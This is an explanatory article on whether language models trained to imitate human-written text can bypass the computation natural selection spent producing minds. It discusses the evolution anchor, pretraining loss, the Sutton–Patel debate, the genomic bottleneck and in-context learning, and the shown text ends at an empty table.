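# Imitation of human-generated data as a shortcut past evolutionary search

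## Background: natural selection as a search, and training by imitation

Human-generated data is the record of what people have written, said and done, such as books, web pages, computer code, transcripts and recorded games. Large language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, begin their training by learning to predict such text one small piece at a time. Natural selection produced human minds over billions of years, and human culture then accumulated what those minds found out. A system that learns from the written results may obtain much of what evolution and culture produced without repeating the search. How far this is true affects how much computation human-level AI would need, and whether systems trained this way stay near the level of the people they imitate.

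### Natural selection as a search

Natural selection needs only three conditions, which Lewontin set out in *The Units of Selection* (1970): individuals in a population have different traits, some of those traits affect how many offspring an individual leaves, and offspring tend to resemble their parents in those traits. While these conditions hold, the population changes. They do not require genes or even living things. Lewontin remarked that cultural inheritance would also work, and described an experiment in which an enzyme repeatedly copied bare RNA, a molecule related to DNA, in a test tube. Copying errors produced variants, and in the presence of a chemical that slows copying, one variant doubled every 2.0 minutes while the original took 4.1.

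In computing, a search is a procedure that tries candidates from a large space of possibilities and keeps the better ones. Natural selection fits that description. The candidates are genomes, each tested by whether the organism carrying it survives and reproduces, and the next generation inherits from those that do. Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes produce new candidates, whether or not they will help. Saying that evolution "searched for" intelligence is shorthand, since the process has no goal and selection favours any trait that leads to more offspring.

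Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, asked what it would take to rerun evolution on computers, and pointed out that evaluating the candidates typically takes more computation than anything else. Proposing a mutation takes almost none, but to find out whether it makes for a better brain, one has to let the brain develop, learn and act.

Much of this testing is wasted, because a new mutation starts out in a single individual, which may leave no copies of it for unrelated reasons. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* puts the chance that a mutation vanishes in the first generation at about e^−(1+*s*) in a large population of steady size, where *s* is the fraction by which the mutation raises the expected number of offspring. For a small advantage, that is about 37%. Even a mutation that raised offspring by half, an enormous advantage,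 would vanish in the first generation about 22% of the time.

Useful changes can also take a long time to turn up. The biologist Richard Lenski's long-running experiment keeps twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in a medium with plenty of citrate, a carbon source they could not use at first. One population evolved the ability to use it after 15 years, but the other eleven still had not after 30 years, as Leon, D'Alton and colleagues reported in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018).

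Intelligence was also only one of many things that affected survival, and it often had drawbacks. Larger brains burn energy and take longer to mature, and in a deadly environment an animal may die before learning becomes useful. Much of selection also went into contests between immune systems and parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom thought an engineer could avoid much of this waste fairly easily, but they could not say whether that would save 5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), 10, or 25.

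### The evolution anchor

The usual figure for the size of this search comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy on when "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, might arrive. The report uses several facts about biology as reference points, or anchors, for the amount of computation that training such a system might take. The largest, the evolution anchor, is an estimate of all the computation that nervous systems performed during natural selection, and it serves as a high-end guess at the computation needed to create human-level AI. The estimate is in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer.

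Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons (about 10^16 seconds) by the number of ancestors alive at any moment (about 10^21) and by the computation of a nematode's nervous system (about 10^4 FLOP per second), which gives about 10^41 FLOP. The nematode, a tiny worm, stands for the average ancestor because small animals are so numerous. All the nematodes alive today together perform about 10^25 FLOP per second, slightly more than Cotra's figure for all living humans.

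The uncertainty spans many orders of magnitude, and Cotra wrote that she had not investigated the inputs very thoroughly. Ahuja and Schmidt collected the main criticisms and estimates in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023). Their own estimate, which starts from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun, gives an upper bound of about 2 × 10^40 FLOP. The highest figure on their list is 10^60, from a critic who wanted to include a simulation of the whole Earth down to its molecules. The gap comes largely from a disagreement about what to count. Cotra counted only brains and left out the environment, which evolution did not have to simulate.

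Shulman and Bostrom had made an earlier estimate by a different method, starting from the number of insect neurons in the world. They concluded that a computer would need to run at between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP per second to repeat the process within a year. Over a year, that comes to roughly 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP, a range that contains Cotra's total of 10^41 but is too wide to be much of a confirmation.

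Cotra herself did not expect AI to cost this much. She gave about 10% probability to the hypothesis that the evolution anchor is the right guide, about 80% to cheaper ones, and the remaining 10% to the possibility that even evolution's total would not be enough. Her overall forecast, which centred on the 2050s, no longer looks plausible. Scott Alexander, looking back from 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traced the miss mainly to the efficiency of training methods, which improved by about 200% a year where Cotra had assumed about 30%. That mistake concerns how quickly developers approach a given amount of computation, and it does not change the estimate of what evolution used. (Alexander gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP. The figure in Cotra's report is 10^41.)

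### How a language model learns from text

The first and longest phase of training is pretraining. Software cuts a huge body of text into tokens, short pieces that are often parts of words. At each point in the text, the model uses the preceding tokens to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token the writer actually used. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, processed 300 billion tokens during pretraining, which Cotra equated with about a hundred human lifetimes of reading. A model that has finished pretraining but had no further training is called a base model.

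The number that pretraining reduces is the cross-entropy loss, which measures how surprised the model is by the actual next token:

L = −(1/N) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens, xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to that token given the ones before it. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

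Suppose 70% of people who write "She put the kettle on the" continue with "stove" and 30% with "hob". A model that assigns these same probabilities has a loss of −ln 0.7, or 0.36, when the next word is "stove" and −ln 0.3, or 1.20, when it is "hob", for an average of 0.61 over many such sentences. A model that assigns each word a probability of 0.5 averages 0.69. A model that assigns 0.95 to "stove" and 0.05 to "hob" averages 0.93, because its loss is 3.00 whenever the next word is "hob".

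No other probabilities would bring the average loss below 0.61. The best possible predictor reproduces the writers' habits in the proportions in which they occur, and the remaining loss comes from variation in what they write. It also reproduces their mistakes. If one writer in twenty gets a date wrong, and nothing earlier in the text helps identify that writer, the best predictor gives the wrong date a probability of 5%.

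The loss doesn't specify how a model arrives at its probabilities, and the method can be more elaborate than the task suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. To do this well, a model has to keep track of how long the current line is. The researchers found that Claude represents the quantities involved as spiral curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves. This shows that training a model to predict text can produce working mechanisms that nobody designed, though one narrow skill is not enough to establish how much of human thinking a model reconstructs.

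### Imitation, reward and distillation

Pretraining is a form of imitation learning, which trains a system to do what a demonstrator did in the same situation. For a language model, the demonstrator is whoever wrote the text, the situation is the text so far, and the action to copy is the next token.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and behaviour that earns a reward becomes more likely. People mostly learn to whistle this way, trying different mouth shapes until one makes a sound. Natural selection is more like this than like learning to tie shoelaces by copying someone, because there was no example to copy.

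A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action in each situation. For example, a small part of a driver's policy might be to brake on amber unless already at the line. A system can learn a policy by imitation or by reinforcement, or learn it by imitation and then improve it by reinforcement.

Distillation is training one system on the outputs of another. For example, a translation program small enough to run on a phone may have learned from sentences that a much larger program translated. Distillation closely resembles imitation learning, except that the teacher is a machine, which may itself have learned from people.

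A 2020 example from Cotra shows how the methods combine. To automate a customer-service line, a company could pretrain a model on internet text until it writes passable English, then train it to predict what human staff said in transcripts of real calls, which is imitation of a narrower group of people. Customers or supervisors would then rate the model's own calls, a second model would learn to predict their ratings, and reinforcement learning would train the first model to give replies with high predicted ratings. Because this last stage replaces the staff's replies with ratings as the standard, the model can learn to say things the staff would not have said. If the finished model were too slow or expensive, the company could distil it into a smaller one.

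### What a person's behaviour carries

A recipe writer might tell the reader to knead the dough until it feels springy, then leave it somewhere warm until it has doubled in size. Judging these things by touch and sight depends on senses that evolved. Leavened bread is a cultural discovery, which cooks passed on for thousands of years before anyone wrote this version down. The particular advice may come from the writer's own failed loaves.

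Most of what people do has this mixed origin. Cotra suggests that babies may start life with some grasp of what faces look like, how languages are structured, how objects move, and where one object ends and another begins. But as Astral Codex Ten notes, the genome cannot contain the vocabulary of a person's native language or the face of a particular mother, so people evolved ways of learning from experience instead. They get much of the rest from culture, which also meets Lewontin's conditions reasonably well, because practices vary, some spread more than others, and people learn them from those who came before.

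Alexander compares evolution to the companies that design AI systems, and next-token prediction to a person's learning from experience. On that view, pretraining corresponds to childhood. But a baby is born with the results of evolution, while a language model starts from random weights. Anything a model comes to share with a newborn must therefore come from the system's design or from the text. Text can carry some of it because people's innate traits shape what they notice, what they think is worth saying, and what they leave out because any reader would know it.

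Text very likely carries traces of genes, culture and individual experience. It is much less clear how much of that inheritance a model recovers from the text, which parts of human thinking are never written down, and whether a system that starts by imitating people can become better than they are.

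## The argument that imitating people skips most of evolution's search

If pretraining recovers much of what genes, culture and experience put into human writing, a developer can obtain a capable system without repeating the search that produced the writers. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution and culture have already produced capable minds, and people have recorded the behaviour of those minds on a large scale.
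2. To predict that behaviour well enough, a system must reproduce much of the ability behind it.
3. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce its loss, can produce such a predictor with far less computation than natural selection used.
4. So building a capable mind need not cost what evolving one did.

The conclusion is only that training the system need not take anywhere near as much compute as the evolution anchor. The system might not think like a person, and training it might still take a lot of compute by ordinary standards.

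### The size of the record

People have recorded a great deal. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, according to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026), while Meta trained its language model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion.

The variety of the training data also matters, as Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from perhaps a billion words of mostly literary text, and getting better at predicting that text did little to improve its performance on other kinds of text. Broader ability appeared with GPT-2, after the researchers switched to web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to.

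The supply of human-generated data is limited, though. Patel reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has compared pretraining data to fossil fuels. Much of what people do is also never written down.

### Sutton's objection

The claim that good prediction requires real ability is much more contentious. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award, rejected it in another interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton* (2025). Patel suggested that a system could not emulate trillions of tokens of internet text without building a world model, an internal model of how things behave that lets it predict what will happen, including after its own actions. Sutton answered that language models mimic people who have a world model, which is different from having one. He said they "have the ability to predict what a person would say" but denied that they can predict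 what will happen.

Sutton also thinks text prediction has no goal. He defines intelligence, following the computer scientist John McCarthy, as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. When Patel proposed next-token prediction as the model's goal, Sutton replied that a goal must involve changing something in the world, and that predicting a token does not influence which token arrives.

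His other complaint is that there is no ground truth, meaning nothing settles whether an answer was right. Patel's main suggestion was that imitation gives a model a "prior", a reasonable starting guess that experience can later correct. Sutton rejected this because a prior is an initial belief about some truth, which he thinks is missing here. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that earns reward, so a system can check what people told it against the reward. A language model in conversation gets no such signal, and its weights stay the same even if the other person says something unexpected.

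One reader in a LessWrong discussion, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, proposed a thought experiment that supports Sutton. If everything in the training data about how life began were replaced with plausible but subtly wrong theories, the reader argued, the model would repeat them. It very likely would, and so would a student who had read only those theories, but the student could also run an experiment.

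Astral Codex Ten argues that brains also learn by predicting their next piece of sense data, and Sutton counts prediction among the basic ways that animals learn, so learning by prediction is not itself the problem. For Sutton, the difference is that an animal's sensations come from the world in response to what the animal does.

### Patel's replies

During the interview, Patel said that a model can predict what a user is likely to say next if asked. Sutton agreed that it would answer well, but said that the user's actual reply would not surprise it in any sense that changed it. Patel then described models that notice partway through a maths problem that their approach is wrong and start again. He also cited the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which he said seem to have the goal of solving problems. Sutton replied that mathematics is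 closer to computation and planning, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned.

They disagreed just as much about children. Patel thinks children begin by imitating, first the sounds their mothers make and later more complicated skills. Sutton sees infants waving their hands and moving their eyes without anyone showing them which movements to make. He said that psychologists know of no basic animal learning process called imitation, and that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

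Patel countered with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on cultural evolution. Nobody can reason out how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, because there are too many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat so that it is safe to eat. Over many generations a culture finds a procedure that works, and young hunters have to copy it before they can improve on it. Sutton accepted this account but called such learning "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". His concession supports the argument for imitation more than he seemed to think, because the seal hunt took a long search to work out and a learner can now copy it, although the learner also needs abilities that copying doesn't provide.

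Patel gave his fullest reply a little later, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025). He accepted that what a person was likely to write is not ground truth, but he thinks imitation obviously helps a model learn from ground truth afterwards. Developers have used reinforcement learning to train models that win Olympiad gold and write entire working applications, and both tasks have real tests of success. He thinks nobody could have trained a model to do these things from scratch. He compares the objection to imitation with telling someone who is pasteurising milk to stop boiling it because people will want to drink it cold. It therefore seems to him a question of wording whether the starting point is a "world model" or only a model of people.

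This is a good answer to the claim that imitation cannot supply a prior, because the later reward provides a standard for judging whether the prior is right. Sutton also made a historical objection. He said that starting from human knowledge need not be bad, but in practice it always has been, because researchers get locked into it and lose to methods that make better use of computation. Even if imitation eventually loses in the same way, it could still produce a first capable system with fewer resources.

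Patel's claim that imitation learning is "just short horizon RL", with each episode one token long, is less convincing. Take the kettle example, where 70% of writers continue with "stove" and 30% with "hob". Suppose a model says "stove" with probability *p* and earns a reward of 1 for matching the writer. Its expected reward is

0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.4*p*

which is greatest when *p* = 1. Reinforcement learning with that reward would teach the model always to say "stove", while cross-entropy loss teaches it to keep the 70/30 split. One could reward the model for its whole set of probabilities instead, but the text would still continue the same way whatever the model guessed. That was Sutton's point about goals.

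### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Much of what people write depends on what happened in the world, which complicates Sutton's distinction between predicting people and predicting the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) gives the examples of a scientific paper's results section and news reports of a particular day's events. To predict the wording of a result before reading it, a system would have to predict how the experiment turned out, and perhaps no human could do that.

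His clearest example uses a hash function, which turns any string of characters into a scrambled code. Computing the code from the string is easy, but with a well-designed function, recovering the string from the code is practically impossible. Suppose a web page lists codes, each followed by the string it came from, and each string is 12 random lower-case letters. To produce each entry, the author only has to make up a string, run the function, and print the code before the string. A predictor sees the code first and has to name the string, out of about 9.5 × 10^16 possibilities. If it can't reverse the function, it can do no better than give each letter a probability of 1/26, for a loss of ln 26, or 3.26, per letter. A predictor that could reverse the function would have a loss near zero. If the page printed the string first, the predictor would only have to compute the function.

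Yudkowsky draws the same contrast for mistakes. Predicting which error a particular person will make takes considerable insight, though making the error takes none. An actress who knows someone well enough to play all their errors is not necessarily as error-prone as that person. Writers also spend hours or days on text that a model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token.

These examples show that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model matches the best authors in its training data, but they don't show that any model will surpass those authors. A model almost certainly won't learn to reverse a hash function, because it gets no credit for nearly being able to, so training has no gradual route to the skill. Other superhuman predictions may have such a route, but no one can tell from the objective which ones do.

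Readers of the post made a related complaint. One accused Yudkowsky of a motte-and-bailey, which means advertising a bold claim and defending a modest one. His title describes the trained models, but he had argued that the training task is a prediction task. Another noted that humans fall short of the maximum on practically all tasks, including chess and computing the digits of pi, so text prediction is not unusual in being "harder than being an actual human".

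The trained model is also an imitator in one sense. A program generates text with a base model by repeatedly drawing a token from the model's probabilities and adding it to the text. The program will therefore reproduce common mistakes made by the people who wrote the training data, at about the rate the model predicts, however much the model's weights encode about the right answer. A comment on the post quotes an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, who calls such models "simulators" because this procedure generates text that follows the patterns of the training data.

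### How models and people compare at prediction

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 participants guess each next token in random passages of web text, showing them the right token after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the participants were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. GPT-Neo-125M, a model about 1,400 times smaller than GPT-3, beat every participant. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, stayed between 26% and 32%. Part of the gap came from the odd way software splits text into tokens. When the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably, though they could not tell how much of that was due to the filter itself.

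GPT-Neo-125M predicts web text better than people do, yet models of its size write far worse than people do. This is a problem for the premise that good prediction requires the writer's ability. If the premise holds, the accuracy required must be well above human level, and nobody has established how far above. Most tokens are probably predictable from grammar, phrasing and common facts, so a model can make much of the possible improvement in prediction before it has to follow a proof or a plot.

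Oh and Linzen offer a reason why models can predict text well without predicting it the way people do. People read more slowly when a word surprises them, so reading times indicate which words they expected. Until about 2022, language models that predicted text more accurately also matched reading times more closely. Among larger models trained on more data, the better predictors now match reading times less closely. Oh and Linzen attribute this mainly to memory. Asked to complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model is much more likely than an average reader to predict "Tupelo". Models also keep an exact record of earlier text, so they can give a repeated passage a probability near one, which people cannot do.

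These results fit Yudkowsky's expectation that models would think differently from people because their task is different. They fit less well with any suggestion that the difference comes from deeper inference, though the evidence for the memory explanation is partly correlational. Both comparisons also involve people reading rather than writing, so they show that models are unlike people trying to guess someone else's next word, which is not the ability anyone hopes to copy.

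### Where the saving comes from

For the predictors that developers have actually built, the claim about computation is easy to check. One version of Llama 3 has 70 billion weights. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six FLOPs per weight per token, which gives

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP

Cotra's total for evolution is more than 10^16 times larger. Even the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 3 × 10^38, is about 5 × 10^13 times larger.

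In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope attributes much of evolution's inefficiency to the loss of nearly everything animals learn when they die. The animals of each generation together perform billions of learning steps, so a great deal is lost. Human culture partly solved this problem by letting people pass on what they knew. AI training avoids it because developers put most of their computation into a single large model, which keeps what it learns throughout training.

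Imitation also gives more guidance per unit of computation than trial and error does. Patel notes that a model rewarded only for the final outcome learns a few bits from an attempt that may be tens of thousands of tokens long, whereas in pretraining the model gets feedback on every token. Natural selection is closer to outcome-only reward, because its feedback on a lifetime of behaviour is the number of surviving offspring.

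The calculation leaves out the researchers' own search. Sutton argues that gradient descent will not make a model generalise well, and that models that do generalise well do so because people kept adjusting the methods until something worked. The omission is small. If 100,000 researchers worked continuously for ten years, their brains would perform about 3 × 10^28 FLOP at Cotra's figure of 10^15 FLOP per second each, which is less than a trillionth of evolution's total. Evolution produced the researchers' brains, but it also produced the brains of the people who wrote the text.

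The calculation doesn't show how much compute it would take to train a predictor good enough to have the writers' abilities. The premise holds for Llama 3, but for the argument to work, it must also hold for whatever model turns out to be good enough.

### Two comparisons with evolution

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, thinks pretraining resembles evolution, but only roughly. In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), he recalled Universe, an early OpenAI project in which he tried to train a system to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Pressing keys at random almost never earned a reward, so the system had almost nothing to learn from. People now build such systems on top of language models, which start with useful representations.

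Karpathy says that animals get their starting point from evolution. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, which he takes to be built in rather than learned. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can train models to imitate internet documents, which also gives the models a lot of built-in knowledge and intelligence. "That's why I call pre-training this crappy evolution," he told Patel. Because the process is so different from evolution, he thinks of the results as "ghosts" rather than animals. In an essay that MarketNews reposted, he describes pretraining as one candidate solution to the "cold start problem", after which developers can use reinforcement learning.

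Patel objected that evolution seems unlike pretraining, which fills a model with facts. He argued that the genome can hold so little that evolution supplies a way of learning rather than the knowledge itself. Karpathy thought he was right to push back, and answered that pretraining supplies both knowledge and the ability to learn, and that the knowledge may even get in the way.

Amodei came to the comparison while trying to explain why pretraining uses trillions of tokens, far more text than a person ever sees. His explanation is that a brain, unlike a language model, starts with regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. He suggested that pretraining belongs in a "middle space" between human evolution and what a person learns on the spot. In-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new task from the text it is given, would then fall between a person's long-term and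 short-term learning. According to the wiki page *Bio Anchors*, Yudkowsky had earlier put the training phase in a similar place, between evolution and a human childhood.

Amodei's version holds up better against Patel's objection, because a process partway between evolution and a lifetime can be expected to supply both ways of learning and things learned. It is also vaguer, since almost any training process would fall in that range. Another of Cotra's reference points, the lifetime anchor, makes it a little more definite. Epoch AI describes this anchor as the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32, which is about 10^24 FLOP at 10^15 FLOP per second. Llama 3's pretraining, at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, is close to that and far below evolution's total. But pretraining uses more than 100,000 times as many words as a person takes in during childhood.

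Amodei says models need the extra words partly because they start from random weights, and that a trained model should be able to learn new things quickly. Patel asked why, in that case, companies put so much effort into building practice environments that teach models to use particular programs such as Slack. Amodei answered that Anthropic isn't trying to cover every skill this way. He expects training on many different tasks to carry over to tasks that weren't in the training, as training on varied text did for GPT-2.

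## Copying what people do versus acquiring their ability to learn

Patel argues against Karpathy that evolution supplies a way of learning rather than knowledge, because a genome can hold so little information. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador had already worked out in 2019 what this limit implies for AI. On his account, pretraining passes on a trained network in a form that evolution never could.

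### A genome too small to list the connections

The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to specify each of the about 7,000 connections between the worm's 302 neurons. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) calculated that the human genome is too small by a factor of about a million to list the brain's connections, even if it did nothing else. It must instead contain rules for wiring up a brain as the brain grows. A short rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can produce a grid of any size. Zador called this compression of evolution's results into a small genome the "genomic bottleneck".

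Quite specific behaviour can still get through the bottleneck. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and layouts, and a mouse reared by foster parents of another species digs like its biological parents. Zador thinks most animal behaviour is innate like this, which counts against the stronger version of Patel's objection. In other cases, evolution supplies a framework and experience fills it in. Young rats form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, but its contents depend on where they are.

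Zador argues that animals combine innate and learned behavior because the combination helps them survive. If two species end up equally capable, but one performs at 98% of its adult level at birth while the other starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, the first will outcompete the second. Learning is worth the delay when conditions change within a lifetime, so an animal may inherit a tendency to look for fruit trees but has to find out where the local ones are.

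Pretraining has no such bottleneck, because gradient descent adjusts every weight directly and developers can copy the finished weights into the next system. Zador thought the bottleneck might be an advantage, since wiring rules general enough to fit in a genome are more likely to work on new problems. He noted that one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so evolution could have given us a bigger one. This is weak evidence, because very large genomes consist mostly of repeated sequences that may do little.

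He also suggested that ordinary neural network training could just as well be called "supervised evolution", because it has to extract from data both what evolution finds and what an animal learns during its life. Amodei's "middle space" is much the same idea.

### Testing the bottleneck

Zador later helped to test the argument in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), which used a small network as the genome and a larger one as the brain. Given the labels of two neurons in the larger network, the small network outputs the weight of the connection between them, so running it on every pair generates the whole larger network. The researchers trained the larger network briefly on a task, adjusted the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, generated a new large network from it, and repeated the cycle.

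For recognising handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 parameters and the small one that generated it had 1,973. Before any training of its own, the large network got 94% of new digits right, compared with 10% for random weights and 98% for a fully trained network. On a harder set of colour photographs, a genome 92 times smaller than the network gave 76% accuracy before training, compared with 89% after full training.

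The generated networks started further along the same learning curve but, to the researchers' surprise, did not learn any faster. On new tasks, starting from the digit network made learning to recognise clothing slightly slower than starting from random weights. But starting from the photograph network helped with house numbers as much as copying all its weights did, although the genome held 92 times fewer values.

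The most favourable result came from a simulated cheetah rewarded for running forward. Ordinary training often produced cheetahs that tumbled on their heads or slid on their backs, whereas the compressed networks ran normally. The compressed networks also adapted sooner when the researchers raised gravity by half. The bottleneck seems to remove tricks that work only in one setting, but these experiments showed it passing on skills much more clearly than an ability to learn.

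In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) applied the method to memory tasks, such as reporting whether the current digit matches the one several steps back. The number of trained parameters grew with the length of memory required when they trained the connections between modules directly, but stayed nearly constant when a small network generated those connections. Both studies used tiny networks and replaced natural selection with gradient descent, so they provide little evidence about how real genomes build brains.

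### Karpathy's "cognitive core"

Karpathy told Patel that pretraining gives a model two unrelated things, knowledge and an ability to learn. The model picks up facts, and because internet text is full of regular procedures, it also builds small circuits that carry out procedures of its own. Karpathy thinks models rely on their knowledge too much, and that this is partly why they do badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet. He would like researchers to find ways of removing some of the knowledge while keeping the "cognitive core", by which he means the algorithms and strategies for solving problems.

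He didn't describe a way to do this, and the two may be hard to separate. Being good at finding bugs, for example, depends partly on knowing many bugs. The evidence from human memory is mixed. Gwern points out in the essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that a model can memorise whole pages after training on them once, while people forget nearly everything they read and generalise better. Some people with extraordinary memories also seem to have had odd difficulties with creativity or generalisation. But experiments find that memorisation helps people understand and generalise.

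### How in-context learning works

In-context learning is the best candidate for a learning ability that comes out of pretraining. It develops because many documents contain patterns that a model could not know in advance. For example, a manual defines its own abbreviations, and a novel introduces a character with an invented name. A model that uses the earlier part of such a document predicts the later part better, so gradient descent strengthens whatever processing does this. That processing still works on new text after training, when the weights no longer change.

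One of the circuits involved, the induction head, finds an earlier appearance of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) confirmed the finding in the Pythia family of small open models. If a novel has already mentioned "Brannoch" and the text now reads "Bran", this circuit alone can suggest "noch".

More generally, one can describe in-context learning as working out which rule produced the text so far:

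p(next | text) = Σᵣ p(next | text, r) · p(r | text)

Here r stands for each rule that might have produced the text. The model's prediction is the average of the rules' predictions, each weighted by how probable that rule is given the text. Suppose an invented language forms its plurals with "-en" in half of all documents and with "-s" in the other half, and writers stick to their usual ending 90% of the time. Before seeing any plurals, the best prediction for "-en" is 50%. After one "-en", the probability that this is an "-en" document is 90%, so the prediction becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. After two, it is 89%, even though the model's parameters have not changed.

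The formula describes an ideal predictor, but researchers understand much less about how a real model approximates one. Karpathy recalled work in which researchers trained a network on pairs of numbers lying on a line. The network learned to fit a line to new pairs, and its internal calculations resembled gradient descent. He thinks language models may do something similar, but says nobody really knows.

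Patel suggested that in-context learning seems more intelligent than pretraining because the model keeps far more information about each token. Llama 3's 70 billion weights store about 0.07 bits per pretraining token, while the model stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in the text it is currently processing, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy agreed, and compared the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago and the current text to working memory. A model's answers about a book are often roughly right, but they are much better if the user pastes in the relevant chapter.

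The ratio exaggerates the difference in learning, though. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes only about 17 bits, so most of those 320 kilobytes must come from the model's processing, which depends on what the weights already contain.

What a model learns in context is also lost when the conversation ends, because the stored values disappear. Software can save notes and insert them into later conversations, but the model has to process them again each time. In October 2025, Karpathy gave this lack of continual learning as one reason he would not hire an AI system as he would an intern. Animals' brains change as they learn during the day, and those changes last into the next day.

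### How much language a learner needs

Saldaña Ulloa estimates that a child is exposed to 10^7 to 10^8 words by adolescence. He cautions that comparing this with the trillions of tokens used to train a model gives only a rough idea of the gap, because web pages are unlike the speech children hear and children also see, touch and respond.

Gwern doubts that these extra sources of information explain the gap. Most of what the senses take in is repetitive, and people who are blind or deaf often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Children can choose what to learn about, but many choose to watch the same video hundreds of times. He also notes that in narrow comparisons on small amounts of data, neural networks often learn about as well as people, which makes it odd that pretraining needs so much data. He guesses that brains generalise well because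 they are enormous relative to the data they receive, and that developers should train much larger networks for relatively few steps. He presents this as testable speculation.

The yearly BabyLM Challenge tests what a model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Its standard tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words and ten passes through them, with no limit on computation, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). The organisers of the first round, Wilcox et al. (2025), concluded that this much data is enough for a model to learn robust generalisations about language, though not yet in a way that resembles how a child learns.

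Later results are consistent with this. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that changes to a model's architecture or training objective helped more than curriculum learning, which presents material in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. The winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in missing words, and the rule for choosing which words to hide changed during training. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), speech addressed to children doesn't consistently help models learn grammar in English, French or German.

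The competition is a loose imitation of childhood, as only 39% of the words in its first corpora were of kinds a child might encounter. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) finds no agreement on what a realistic corpus would contain, or on how far the tests measure a grasp of syntax. Still, a model starting from random weights seems able to learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. The trillions of tokens are probably needed mostly for other things, such as facts, rare vocabulary and specialised skills.

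### A model that trained on no human language

In *Learning to Learn a Language* (October 2026), Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich tried to give a model an ability to learn language without showing it any natural language. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with 300 million weights. All of its training text came from artificial "languages", with a new one for each training sequence.

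Each language is a small random machine with 8 to 32 nodes, each holding a number between −1 and 1. At every step, the nodes update from one another by randomly chosen equations, with a little random noise. Some nodes update less often, from every second step to every 64th, which creates long-range patterns. Eight of the nodes each output a 0 or a 1, depending on which half of the range their number falls in, and together these make one byte, the unit in which computers store text. The sequences contain no words, but their statistics resemble those of real text. Because no language appeared twice, the model could reduce its loss only by working out each new language from the sequence itself.

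After training the model on 150 billion bytes of this data, the researchers froze its weights and gave it Wikipedia text in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. They measured its cross-entropy loss in bits per byte, on which guessing uniformly scores 8. After a million bytes of context, scores had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language. Part of the variation comes from how computers store different scripts, since a Chinese character takes three bytes and an English letter takes one.

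The same weights also worked on other material. The table gives bits per byte for the model and for PPMd, a compression program that also adapts to a file as it reads.

| Material | PPMd | Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's model |
|---|---|---|
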